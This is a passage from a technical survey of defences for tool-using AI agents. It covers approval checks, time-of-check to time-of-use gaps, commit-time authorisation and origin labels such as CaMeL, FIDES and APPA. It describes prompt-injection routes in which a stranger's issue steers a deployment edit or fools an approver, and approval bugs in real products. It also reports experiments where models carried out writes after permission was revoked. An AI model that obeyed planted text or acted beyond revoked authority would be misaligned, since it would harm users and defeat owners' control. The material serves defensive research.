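The comparison also leaves out part of YoloFS. Wu, Chen and colleagues reproduced what the agent sees, but not the permission requests for sensitive files, and they counted harmful changes that were still waiting for review, which an attentive user could have rejected. The evidence on permission prompts is a reason not to rely on users doing so, although a list of file changes is easier to judge than a command.

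### Evidence that an attacker can influence

An approver that sees more of a session also reads more text from strangers. CAPER's effects report can contain file names, diffs and output that an attacker wrote, and the session history includes shortened tool results. In the running example, the approver might read the stranger's issue along with the maintainer's request. The approver is instructed to treat all this as evidence and never as orders, but models do not reliably distinguish the two. Auto Mode's classifier avoids most of this risk by leaving out tool results, but as a result it cannot see what a command did.

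Neither set of tasks measures how serious the risk is. SABER includes planted instructions, but they target the agent, not CAPER's approver. An attacker who knew about CAPER could write text to reassure the approver, or split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless. CAPER judges one command at a time, whereas Cordon waits for the whole task.

Like YoloFS, CAPER can miss delayed harm. The approver is instructed to look for delayed effects, but this helps only if the report contains some sign of them.

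CAPER's container has no network access because a rollback cannot undo effects outside the container. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest allowing access to approved package sources, or recording other requests and returning placeholder answers. Like an outbox, these measures don't handle requests that change an outside service and need a real answer.

CAPER reviews only shell commands, so if the agent made the deployment edit with its editing tool, the edit would bypass both CAPER and Auto Mode's classifier. Running the edit to discover its effect would add little anyway, since the edit already shows what will change. If the agent used a shell command instead, CAPER's report would show the new release target. But the report traces data only through the files a process has read, so it would not show that a sentence in a stranger's issue led the agent to change the target. The approver would have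 to work that out from the history, which includes the stranger's own explanation of why the change is necessary.

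## Making the approval cover exactly what is carried out

Most systems record an approval first and act on it later, so a reviewer's correct decision can still lead to a wrong action if something relevant changes in between. CAPER avoids this for shell commands by keeping the exact result that its approver judged. The risk remains for messages and deployments, which have to wait until after the decision.

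Security engineers call the resulting error a *time-of-check to time-of-use* failure, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) were the first to study it in agents built on language models, in *Mind the Gap*. They wrote 66 user tasks and tried three defenses: rewriting prompts, monitoring the facts an agent had checked, and merging tools so that less could happen between the check and the action. Together, these reduced the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%.

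### Three ways an approval can fail

An owner may withdraw the approval. Suppose the maintainer in the running example approves a release, then revokes the approval. The files have not changed, so a check that only compares file versions passes, and the release goes out.

What an approved command does can change after the approval. OpenClaw, an agent controlled through chat apps, used to tie approval of a script command only to the command's text. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrite the script, and run the new contents under the old approval.

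The approval may also cover a different effect from the one the system carries out, even if nothing changes between the check and the action. For example, an agent may have permission to update ticket 42 but send a request that updates ticket 99.

*Approve What, Exactly?* explains that under European payment rules, the code confirming an online payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either one makes the code invalid. Many agents lack an equivalent safeguard. In four of the eight agent runtimes where the researchers could measure this, an action could change after it was approved and before it ran.

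### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called *commit-time authorisation*. At the moment an effect commits, at least one complete and current justification must authorise that exact effect. A justification has five parts:

| Part | What it establishes | For the build repair in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, *g* | Someone with the right to approve the effect has done so, and the approval still stands | The maintainer's approval of the repair |
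| Premises, *P* | The facts behind the approval still hold | The source files are still at the version the maintainer reviewed |
| Dependencies, *O* | Earlier steps have finished | The tests are complete |
| Binding, *b* | The request matches the approved effect | The edits are identical to the ones the maintainer saw |
| Eligibility, *e* | The route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent |

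Let *c* be the exact effect, described by its identifier, target, operation and a digest of its content (a short fingerprint that changes if the content does). Let σ be the current state according to the services responsible for each fact, and let *x* = (σ, *c*). Under a policy Π, a justification *J* = (*g*, *P*, *O*, *b*, *e*) is valid when

Valid<sub>Π</sub>(*x*, *J*) ≡ Shape<sub>Π</sub>(*J*) ∧ Trusted<sub>Π</sub>(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live<sub>σ</sub>(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current<sub>σ</sub>(*P*) ∧ Ready<sub>σ</sub>(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible<sub>σ</sub>(*e*).

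The last five conditions test the five parts. "Shape" means *J* contains everything the policy requires, exactly once. "Trusted" means each claim comes from a service entitled to make it, and "Coherent" means every claim names *J* as the justification it belongs to. A policy may omit premises, dependencies or eligibility, but it must require a grant and a binding.

Several justifications may support the same effect, for instance when two maintainers have approved it. If 𝒞 is the set of them, the rule is

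CTA<sub>Π</sub>(*x*, 𝒞) ≡ ∃*J* ∈ 𝒞. Valid<sub>Π</sub>(*x*, *J*).

If one maintainer withdraws, the other's approval is enough. But the same justification has to pass every test.

### Mixing two approvals

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the difference with a support ticket. While ticket 42 is at version 7, the owner gives approval 3, which allows an agent to change the ticket's status. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8 and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

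Now the agent tries to change the status. A system that checks each part separately finds that approval 3 is live and that the claim issued with approval 4 matches the ticket's current version. Both checks pass, so the system makes the change.

| Combination | Is the approval live? | Is the version current? | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 with its own version, 7 | Yes | No | Refuse |
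| Approval 4 with its own version, 8 | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Approval 3 with version 8 | Yes | Yes | Refuse, because the parts belong to different approvals |

Nobody approved the combination in the last row. The owner approved the change based on version 7 of the ticket. The edit might have added a reason not to make the change, and the owner has withdrawn the only approval that took the edit into account.

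Santos-Grueiro calls this *evidence pooling*. Both claims are genuine and current, so it requires no forgery. A program could do it by accident if it took the latest status from an approval service and the latest version from a ticket service. Only the coherence condition rules out this mixture. If approval 4 were still live, the system could authorise the change using approval 4's own complete justification.

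Pooling appears only in cases that the experimenter constructed, so nobody knows how often it happens in practice.

### The gate and the final check

COMMITGATE is the program that applies the rule. It sits between the agent and the sink, the component that makes an effect durable. A trusted adapter collects signed claims directly from the services that own the facts. The agent can pass along identifiers of justifications, but it cannot create or alter the claims.

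COMMITGATE checks the justifications in order and selects the first valid one. This decision is provisional because the owner could revoke the approval a moment later. The sink therefore checks again in the same indivisible step that makes the change, for example while holding a lock that blocks other changes.

In a test on three systems, each defence faced 12 effects that it should have refused. Rechecking the resource just before the write let nine through. A sink that checked the full justification as part of the write let none through, with or without COMMITGATE in front of it, so the safety comes from the sink's check. COMMITGATE adds selection logic that different services can share and reports which evidence was missing.

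### When separate services hold the approval and the resource

A lock in the ticket service cannot stop a separate approval service from revoking an approval. COMMITGATE handles this with a *reservation*, a short-lived permission for one exact effect. The approval service checks the justification and issues the reservation. The ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write, so nobody can use it twice.

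The check and the reservation must also happen in a single step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of purchasing agents that share a limited quantity, where two agents can both reserve the last item if the system checks the remaining quantity in one step and reserves it in another.

Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation with simpler checks in 300 runs, with the same outcome in all 15 runs of each combination:

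| Situation | No check | Ticket version only | Agent's program rechecks both services | Recheck just before the write | COMMITGATE with reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |
| Owner revokes before the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Owner revokes after the check | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Wrongly applied | Refused |
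| A fresh approval replaces the old one | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied | Applied |

Once issued, a reservation remains usable until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval behind it. This table does not show that weakness because, in every run with a revocation, the owner revoked the approval before the approval service issued a reservation. If a reservation lasts for time τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ticket service can use it for up to τ + 2ε. Immediate revocation would require the two services to coordinate the commit itself.

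*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a protocol for writes whose outcome is unknown. The protocol allows a replacement reservation only after the service has certified that the original had no effect and can no longer have one.

### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of the rule in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. In the model, the selection procedure returns only complete, valid justifications. If every write passes through the sink and every commit is indivisible, then every committed effect had a valid justification when it was committed, even if approvals and versions changed between steps. Each reservation can be used only once, for one exact effect.

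Another result rules out pooling. If the services issue honest claims with unique identifiers, and the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification contains a live approval given at the current version. Both assumptions about the services are necessary, because the mixed justification becomes valid if a service reuses an identifier or attaches version 8 to approval 3.

The proofs cover the model, not the Python programs that implement it. They also leave out crash recovery and the cryptography behind the signatures, and they can't show that a policy lists every fact that matters. A counterexample written in Lean shows that an incomplete policy can permit a forbidden effect even when the sink works perfectly.

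### Failures in released products

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about bugs that vendors had fixed. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two concern Cursor, and two concern Claude Code.

In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. For example, if a branch had the same name as the identifier of the fixed plugin version a user had approved, Claude Code could install the plugin from the newest version of that branch instead. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change to a script, a search path, a link, a configuration entry or a policy. In Cursor, for example, a user who had once accepted a harmless tool server in a shared project got no warning when an attacker replaced its command with a malicious one, according to MITRE (2025).

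The 12 cases matter because rechecking for changes would not have prevented them. The advisories are weak evidence of how common such bugs are, since most come from one product and the selection excluded several other kinds of approval bug.

Agent frameworks can have the same gap. In the version Santos-Grueiro examined, LangChain, a framework for building agents, matched approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list and did not recheck outside facts before running the actions. LangChain now recommends a newer mode that ties each decision to an identifier, which prevents mix-ups between waiting actions, but the tool still runs as soon as the decision arrives.

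Even a rejection may not stop an action. In LangChain, a developer can write a condition for when an action needs review, and LangChain checks it again when the agent resumes. If the action no longer meets the condition, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four public workflows for n8n, an automation tool, that carried out protected actions after someone had clicked "Reject".

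### How agents respond when authority changes

An agent might notice by itself that it no longer has permission. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. The agent got no signal, a notice of the change, or a tool for checking the current status. Without a protected sink, the models completed this many tasks through unauthorised effects:

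| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The figures for Fable leave out runs that its provider refused as possible cyber misuse. They may therefore not be comparable with the others.

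The results without a signal are partly due to the test's design, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools could have revealed the change, yet each model still completed the action without authority in more than half of the cases it answered. A status tool helped GPT because GPT used it after 34 of the 36 changes, whereas Sonnet used it after only 12.

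Notices worked much better, but an owner can always revoke an approval after the agent last checks it. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with notices happened because the model requested the write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive.

Standard performance scores can miss changes made after permission is revoked. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the owner revoked permission just before the first change. Without protection, every model except Qwen still made the change in all three runs and got full marks, because the scorer only compares the final database with the expected one.

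### Results in OpenHands and LangChain

Santos-Grueiro had OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, fix two old bugs in a software library and publish the result. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production, the version that users receive. The instructions named a separately approved test site as an alternative.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 such production releases when the release service checked only the files. When the service also checked the approval, they made none, and all 12 releases with a valid approval still went through. After a silent revocation, the agents published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. An agent can therefore continue the task after a refusal if it has another permitted route. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

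In LangChain, the five models attempted 131 writes under the new rule. The protected system applied the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. In a paired comparison, LangChain alone applied 28 writes whose authority had lapsed while they waited for a decision, and the protected system refused all 28. The models had no chance to react because the authority lapsed after their last turn.

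In one LangChain failure, a model requested two writes to the same ticket, and the owner approved both when the ticket was at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, without any outside change, so the second no longer matched its approval. LangChain still made the second write with all five models.

The policy being enforced also determines which writes count as unauthorised, so the protected results show that the software enforces its stated policy, not that the policy is right. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate system that helps agents recover from errors. Checks based on the original approval stopped none of 112 scripted operations whose authority was out of date, while rechecking the approval before each operation stopped all 112.

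### Delays and refused writes

COMMITGATE adds little delay. It typically took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler program to decide whether to admit a request. The complete path took 47 to 57 milliseconds, and COMMITGATE's extra work averaged less than one millisecond of that. The simpler program used the same reservations, so the comparison leaves out the time the reservations take.

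More changes fail when workers compete for the same resource. When 16 workers tried to change one ticket at once, at most one succeeded, because its write changed the ticket's version and the other 15 approvals were valid only for the old one. The simpler program had the same problem.

A policy can also refuse writes unnecessarily. In the LangChain tests, each approval covered the whole ticket, so the system refused several writes after someone changed a field the agent never used. Tying the approval to the relevant facts avoids this, but somebody has to work out which facts are relevant.

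### Naming every fact that matters

Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured the effect of leaving facts out of a check. The test included 4,403 actions that had become invalid after a first check. Relying on the first check alone let all of them through. Rechecking only the action let through 60.5%, and rechecking only its authority and surrounding state let through 39.0%. Rechecking everything together stopped all the invalid actions and kept every valid one.

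But Shu's complete check let through 25% of 2,560 attacks that other researchers had written. Those attacks also exploited facts the check did not cover, such as where data came from and how it had been transformed.

This is especially difficult in software projects, because one file often relies on others. Suppose the maintainer approves a release workflow that reads the deployment file. The agent could then change the release target by editing the deployment file, without touching the approved workflow.

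Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, looked for such changes in the history of 20 public repositories. Of 542 commits that changed a file the approved run would read, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched. All were ordinary development. The share varied widely between repositories, and Hossen chose them for how their files depend on one another, so 55% is not an estimate for software in general.

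An approval tied to a snapshot of the whole repository would cover every file, but any unrelated edit would cancel it. Listing only the relevant files is more precise but easier to get wrong. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, 59 of 62 lists covered every relevant file. Two of the other three were for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from text files, yet included no Terraform files. Hossen recommends taking the list from the deployment tool's record or from a declared manifest, and treating the agent's list as a proposal.

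OpenClaw now ties an approval to the exact command, directory and environment, and also tries to tie it to the contents of one script. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't run the command under that approval. This is safer than guessing the file, but it excludes many ordinary build commands.

The rule also depends on services that the user may not control. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) points out that an agent framework cannot close the last gap before a write to an outside service unless the service supports a conditional update or a transaction. Without that support, or if the agent has another way to reach the service, the write may still go through after the owner revokes the approval.

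### Whether "always allow" can qualify

Asking for a new approval every time would bring back approval fatigue, so many products let users choose "always allow". Santos-Grueiro argues that such a rule can count as a grant if the system records what the rule covers, including everything that goes into the operation, and derives a separate claim from it for each exact effect. The other parts of the justification must still hold every time.

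Some versions of "always allow" have covered more than the user probably intended. Programs such as `env` and `timeout` run another command given to them. According to OSV, a vulnerability database, OpenClaw stored the outer program when a user chose "allow-always", so approving one harmless command could let different commands run later without a prompt. The fix stores the inner program, and a later fix made such approvals store the arguments too.

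In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, an ordinary approval applies to one call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* also documents an "always approve" option, which applies to every later call to the same tool in that run. A user who chooses this option for a tool that posts comments has approved comments that have not been written yet. Commit-time authorisation would allow this if the recorded rule covers any text, because the policy sets how broad a grant may be.

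A system can narrow a standing approval for a script or workflow by tying it to the files the run reads, so that the approval lasts only until one of them changes. In Hossen's repositories, the system would have had to ask again after about one commit in ten.

A maintainer who always allows edits to project files has also allowed the deployment edit in the running example. That edit would then have a live grant and could pass every other test, because the justification records who approved it but not who suggested it.

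## Labelling data by its origin and carrying the labels forward

To refuse the deployment edit because a stranger suggested it, a checker needs the edit's *provenance*, meaning the sources it came from. A system can track this with *origin labels*. The harness labels each piece of data with where it came from or how far to trust it, and copies the label to anything derived from that data. If the agent summarises the stranger's issue, the summary gets the issue's label.

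The harness stores the labels outside the text that the model reads, so planted text can't change them. GitHub's integrity filtering uses similar labels to decide what an agent may read. The systems in this section carry the labels through the whole task and use them to decide what the agent may do.

### Secrecy and trust

Security researchers have worked with such labels since the 1970s. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed arranging them in a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. Information may move only where the ordering allows, and a value computed from two sources gets the least restrictive label that covers both of theirs.

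Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe using these labels to protect *confidentiality* and *integrity*. For confidentiality, a rule named after Bell and LaPadula bars sensitive data from reaching anyone who isn't authorised to receive it. For integrity, Biba's 1977 rule bars low-trust data from influencing an action that requires higher trust.

A system can enforce a confidentiality rule without an integrity rule. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which protects only confidentiality. In tests with eight attacks, it leaked at most 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Stopping the deployment edit would require an integrity rule, because the edit reveals nothing private.

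A label can cover both properties as a pair (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read the data and *t* is its level of trust. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, combine two labels like this:

(*R*, *t*) ∧ (*R′*, *t′*) = (*R* ∩ *R′*, min(*t*, *t′*)).

When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is only as trusted as the less trusted source. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the sales. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco without approval.

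Before each action, the system compares the label with what the action requires. If *A* is the set of people who will see the result and *q* is the minimum level of trust, the action may go ahead only if

*A* ⊆ *R* and *q* ≤ *t*.

### The build repair, step by step

Suppose the project in the running example keeps its build logs private. Its policy lets untrusted text influence edits to the source code, because those edits wait in a staging area that only the maintainers can see. Changes to the deployment file require trusted input. The *context label* in the table combines the labels of everything the model has read so far.

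| Step | Label of the item, or requirement of the action | Context label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer makes the request | (everyone, trusted) | (everyone, trusted) | – |
| The agent reads the issue | (everyone, untrusted) | (everyone, untrusted) | – |
| It reads the build log | (maintainers, trusted) | (maintainers, untrusted) | – |
| It reads the source files | (everyone, trusted) | (maintainers, untrusted) | – |
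| It proposes the source repair | Maintainers will see it; untrusted input is enough | (maintainers, untrusted) | Allowed |
| It proposes a public comment | Everyone will see it; untrusted input is enough | (maintainers, untrusted) | Refused |
| It proposes the deployment edit | Maintainers will see it; requires trusted input | (maintainers, untrusted) | Refused |

The system refuses the deployment edit without searching the issue for signs of an attack, so the stranger can't get around it by rewording the request. But, like Cordon's rule about secrets, it can also block a harmless message, such as a comment saying that the build works again.

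### How one sentence taints everything after it

In an ordinary program, labels can follow each value precisely. The sum of two numbers, for example, depends only on those numbers. A language model's response may depend on all of its input, so *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each response the combined label of everything the model received.

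This is safe, but it leads to *over-tainting*, in which the system marks data as untrusted even though the untrusted source didn't affect it. Each new item the agent reads can only remove permitted readers from the context label or lower its level of trust. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no sequence of reads can therefore clear a refusal caused by too little trust or too few permitted readers. If the agent reads a stranger's sentence in the morning, that can block every sensitive action for the rest of the day.

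Over-tainting also blocks actions the user asked for. Suppose the maintainer requested the deployment change, and the agent then read the issue. The context label is the same as when only the stranger requested the change, so the system refuses it in both cases. The label shows which sources could have influenced the edit. Statistical methods can estimate which ones did, but they can be wrong.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

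CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a model write the plan before it sees any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and returns the value in a set format.

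For example, a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. The plan has three steps:

1. Read the messages in the channel.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send the message to that address.

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that examines the call and its arguments' labels to allow or deny the call.

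An instruction planted in the channel can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model never reads it. But it might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, fixing the plan protects the choice and order of actions, but not the values passed to them. CaMeL relies on its labels to protect those values. The attacker's address has a label showing that it came from the channel, so a policy can block anything from being sent to it.

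In the running example, CaMeL can separate two cases that would get the same context label. The deployment change is in the plan if the maintainer requests it, but not if only the stranger does. The repair is harder to plan because the privileged model has no information about which files are broken. It could leave the choice of file to the quarantined model, but the stranger's text could then steer that choice towards the deployment file, and only a policy would stop the edit.

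CaMeL's interpreter can also miss that untrusted text influenced a value. Suppose a plan sets the release target to "production" and changes it to "test" if the issue mentions testing. If the issue doesn't mention testing, the interpreter skips the change, and the target may keep its trusted label even though the stranger's text determined the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identified this kind of gap, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, has the same gap. Better tracking in the interpreter could fix this flaw.

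CaMeL checks its policies only as it reaches each call, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Their program looks for a path through the plan that would break a rule, such as a ban on sending messages to untrusted recipients. If it finds such a path, it describes it to the privileged model, which can then write a different plan.

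### FIDES: keeping untrusted text behind a variable

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It avoids tainting the context by hiding some of the results:

1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the context label.
2. If showing a piece of the result would make the context label more restrictive, FIDES stores that piece and gives the model only a variable name. The model still sees the other pieces.
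3. The model can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES fills in the contents, with their label, when it makes the call.
4. If the model needs to know what is in the variable, it can open it, which taints the context, or put a question to a quarantined model.

This works well when the model doesn't need to read the data. For example, the model can forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. A policy can require that the recipient come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message.

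FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, whereas free text could contain a new instruction. FIDES therefore includes the answer's type in its label, and a policy may accept a yes or no where it would refuse a sentence. The answer can still be false, though, and if the question is whether to change the release target, the attacker needs only that one bit to change it.

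Costa and colleagues call a task *data-independent* if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it regardless of what the data contain, as when an agent forwards emails to a colleague. Carrying out today's items on a to-do list is *data-dependent*, because the right actions depend on what the list says. For data-dependent tasks, the model has to read the data or rely on narrow questions about them. FIDES does not prevent an observer from learning something confidential from which tools the agent calls, which may happen.

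### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo tests when its policies were on. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, both of which are now long out of date.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. They also tested their own system, ELBA. The table gives the range of results without an attack across Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4.

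| System | Tasks completed with policies | Tasks completed without policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 4–6 of 21 | 13–17 of 21 |
| ELBA | 8–10 of 21 | 14–18 of 21 |

None of the attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off. On this test, the policies therefore greatly reduced the useful work completed without stopping any additional attacks. But real attackers can adapt, unlike AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

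### Labels enforced by a programming language

In language-based agent control, the agent acts by writing programs in a language whose type checker rejects forbidden operations before they run. Zhou and colleagues use Haskell, in which a program's type shows what effects it can have, such as writing to a file.

One of their agents compiles bibliographies and may use only entries from DBLP, a computer-science database. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of a special "trusted" type, which the agent can get only from the function that fetches entries from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but it can't invent one. None of its 925 citations were false, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search.

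ELBA tracks information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that updates the context label as the program runs. An agent can start a subagent in a separate computation to read untrusted text. The subagent's label becomes untrusted, but the parent receives a sealed result and keeps its own label. ELBA's subagent can still use any tool that accepts its lower level of trust, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model has no tools.

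Since ordinary attacks no longer worked, Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received planted text, they replaced its instructions with that text, so it carried out the attacker's orders. Between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but none succeeded with policies in 735 runs per model. That result reflects the team's review of 29 runs that AgentDojo had scored wrongly.

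This is much better evidence for labels than the ordinary AgentDojo scores, because it shows that the policies work even when the model fails to resist an attack. But the policies also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 67–76% to 40–48%. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL, mainly because it queries the model again as new data arrive.

### SPA: labels that last beyond one request

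An agent that remembers earlier work can store an attack for later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's bank account number, and on Tuesday tells the agent to pay the invoice. The payment request is genuine, but the account number is still untrusted.

The SPA system stores each result with its label. When the user makes a new request, the planning model receives a description of the stored item, such as "invoice details", but not its contents. The model writes a complete plan, and SPA checks every step before running any of them. If the plan retrieves the invoice, the account number keeps its original label, and SPA can block a payment that uses it.

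When a plan branches on untrusted data, SPA also treats every step in both branches as influenced by that data. This covers the kind of case that CaMeL's interpreter can miss.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They also split each task into several requests so that later requests depended on stored results.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
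|---|---|---|
| One request, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| One request, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

On single requests, the checks stopped the four attacks that had succeeded in 949 attempts, but the agent completed little more than half as many tasks. SPA rejected about 53% of the plans, typically because they passed untrusted results to a tool that required trusted input. When an earlier request had stored the necessary item, later plans retrieved it from memory 89.9% of the time.

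The attacks were a weak test of delayed harm, because only 0.6% succeeded even when the planning model could read the stored contents and had no label checks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of strict labels than about how much protection they add.

### APPA: what to do after a refusal

SPA ends a request when it finds a forbidden step. APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, tells the agent how it could proceed instead. There are four main remedies:

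- The agent completes a missing earlier step.
- A person, a fixed rule or another model approves this one call, within limits set beforehand.
- A program approved in advance transforms the data, for instance by removing secrets.
- The agent does the risky reading in a separate branch.

A branch starts with a copy of the conversation and the conversation's label. In one example, a support agent needs to read a public issue before updating an internal database. It first specifies that the answer must consist of a ticket number, a severity from a list and a component from a list. The branch reads the issue, becomes untrusted and returns only those three values. APPA then discards the branch's conversation, so the parent never reads the issue's text.

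The branch could still return a false severity. Whoever deploys APPA has to decide whether the parent may treat such values as trusted. If not, the values keep their untrusted label and taint the parent when the branch returns them.

APPA evaluates a call by the label the call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, because the context is still clean before the call. APPA also checks the tool's actual result, in case it differs from what the tool declared.

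When a tool has not been labelled, APPA marks the trust or readership of its results as unknown. The agent can keep working with these results until a sensitive action depends on them. A program approved in advance must then assign a label, and if none exists, APPA refuses the action. This lets developers add labels gradually, starting with the tools that matter most.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 simulated office tasks designed to test recovery. With APPA, agents completed between 88% and 90% of the runs, and none of the 600 runs ended in a successful attack. With the protections off, agents completed slightly more of the runs, between 90% and 92.5%, but between 30% and 39.5% ended in a successful attack.

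Most of this usefulness came from the remedies. With one model, completion fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% without suggested remedies. On AgentThreatBench, an existing set of tests, APPA completed 64.2% to 76.7% of runs, and again no attack succeeded.

The team also tested two FIDES configurations. On Bench-Corp, these completed 36% to 46% of runs and let attacks through in 26% to 35%. But the team wrote the policies for both and left out several rules that the tasks depended on, such as exact recipients and the required order of steps. The comparison is therefore poor evidence against FIDES, and one FIDES configuration did better than APPA in some AgentThreatBench tests.

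### Building origin into the model

In *Origin Is All You Need*, published in September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu give the model itself information about where text comes from by labelling each token with one of four origins: the system's instructions, the model's earlier output, the user's input or outside content. They also change attention, the calculation that determines how much one token draws on another. The usual attention score for tokens *i* and *j* depends only on their content, so they add a learned term *b*(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r*<sub>j</sub>) that depends on their origins. After training, this term strongly reduces attention from the model's output to outside content.

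Attacks almost never succeeded on four sets of tests, and the model also resisted attacks designed with full access to its internals. This resistance could be a useful extra defence. But it is learned behaviour, so it can't rule out a forbidden action, and a checker can't use it to identify which source led to a particular edit.

### When the user wants the agent to follow a stranger

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to upgrade a library by following the migration guide on the library's website. The guide says to rename two functions and add a setting to the deployment file. Its author has no more authority over the project than the person who filed the issue, but this time the maintainer wants the agent to follow the instructions.

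A strict integrity rule blocks the deployment edit, so the upgrade fails. If the maintainer labels the whole website as trusted, the rule allows the edit, but anything that the site's owner or an intruder adds to the page is also trusted.

CaMeL has trouble planning this task because the steps are in a document that the planning model must not read. FIDES could have a quarantined model pick steps from a list, but somebody would have to write the list first, and the maintainer is relying on the guide to learn the steps. In Costa and colleagues' terms, the task is data-dependent, since a different guide would require different edits.

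ELBA and APPA handle it better. In ELBA, a subagent could read the guide and edit the source code itself, if the policy allows untrusted input there. In APPA, the maintainer could approve the one edit to the deployment file. But in both systems, someone still has to decide whether the guide may determine that setting. The "untrusted" label doesn't help with that decision, because the guide and the malicious issue both have it.

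*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a web browser, which runs scripts from other sites but usually knows the address each script came from and can restrict what the script does. Users often give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to find the rest as they work, but an instruction's source is harder to establish than a script's. Even a perfect record of sources would not show how much the maintainer meant to delegate to the guide. A label for the whole context is too coarse to express that, so a policy needs separate rules for the parts of an action.

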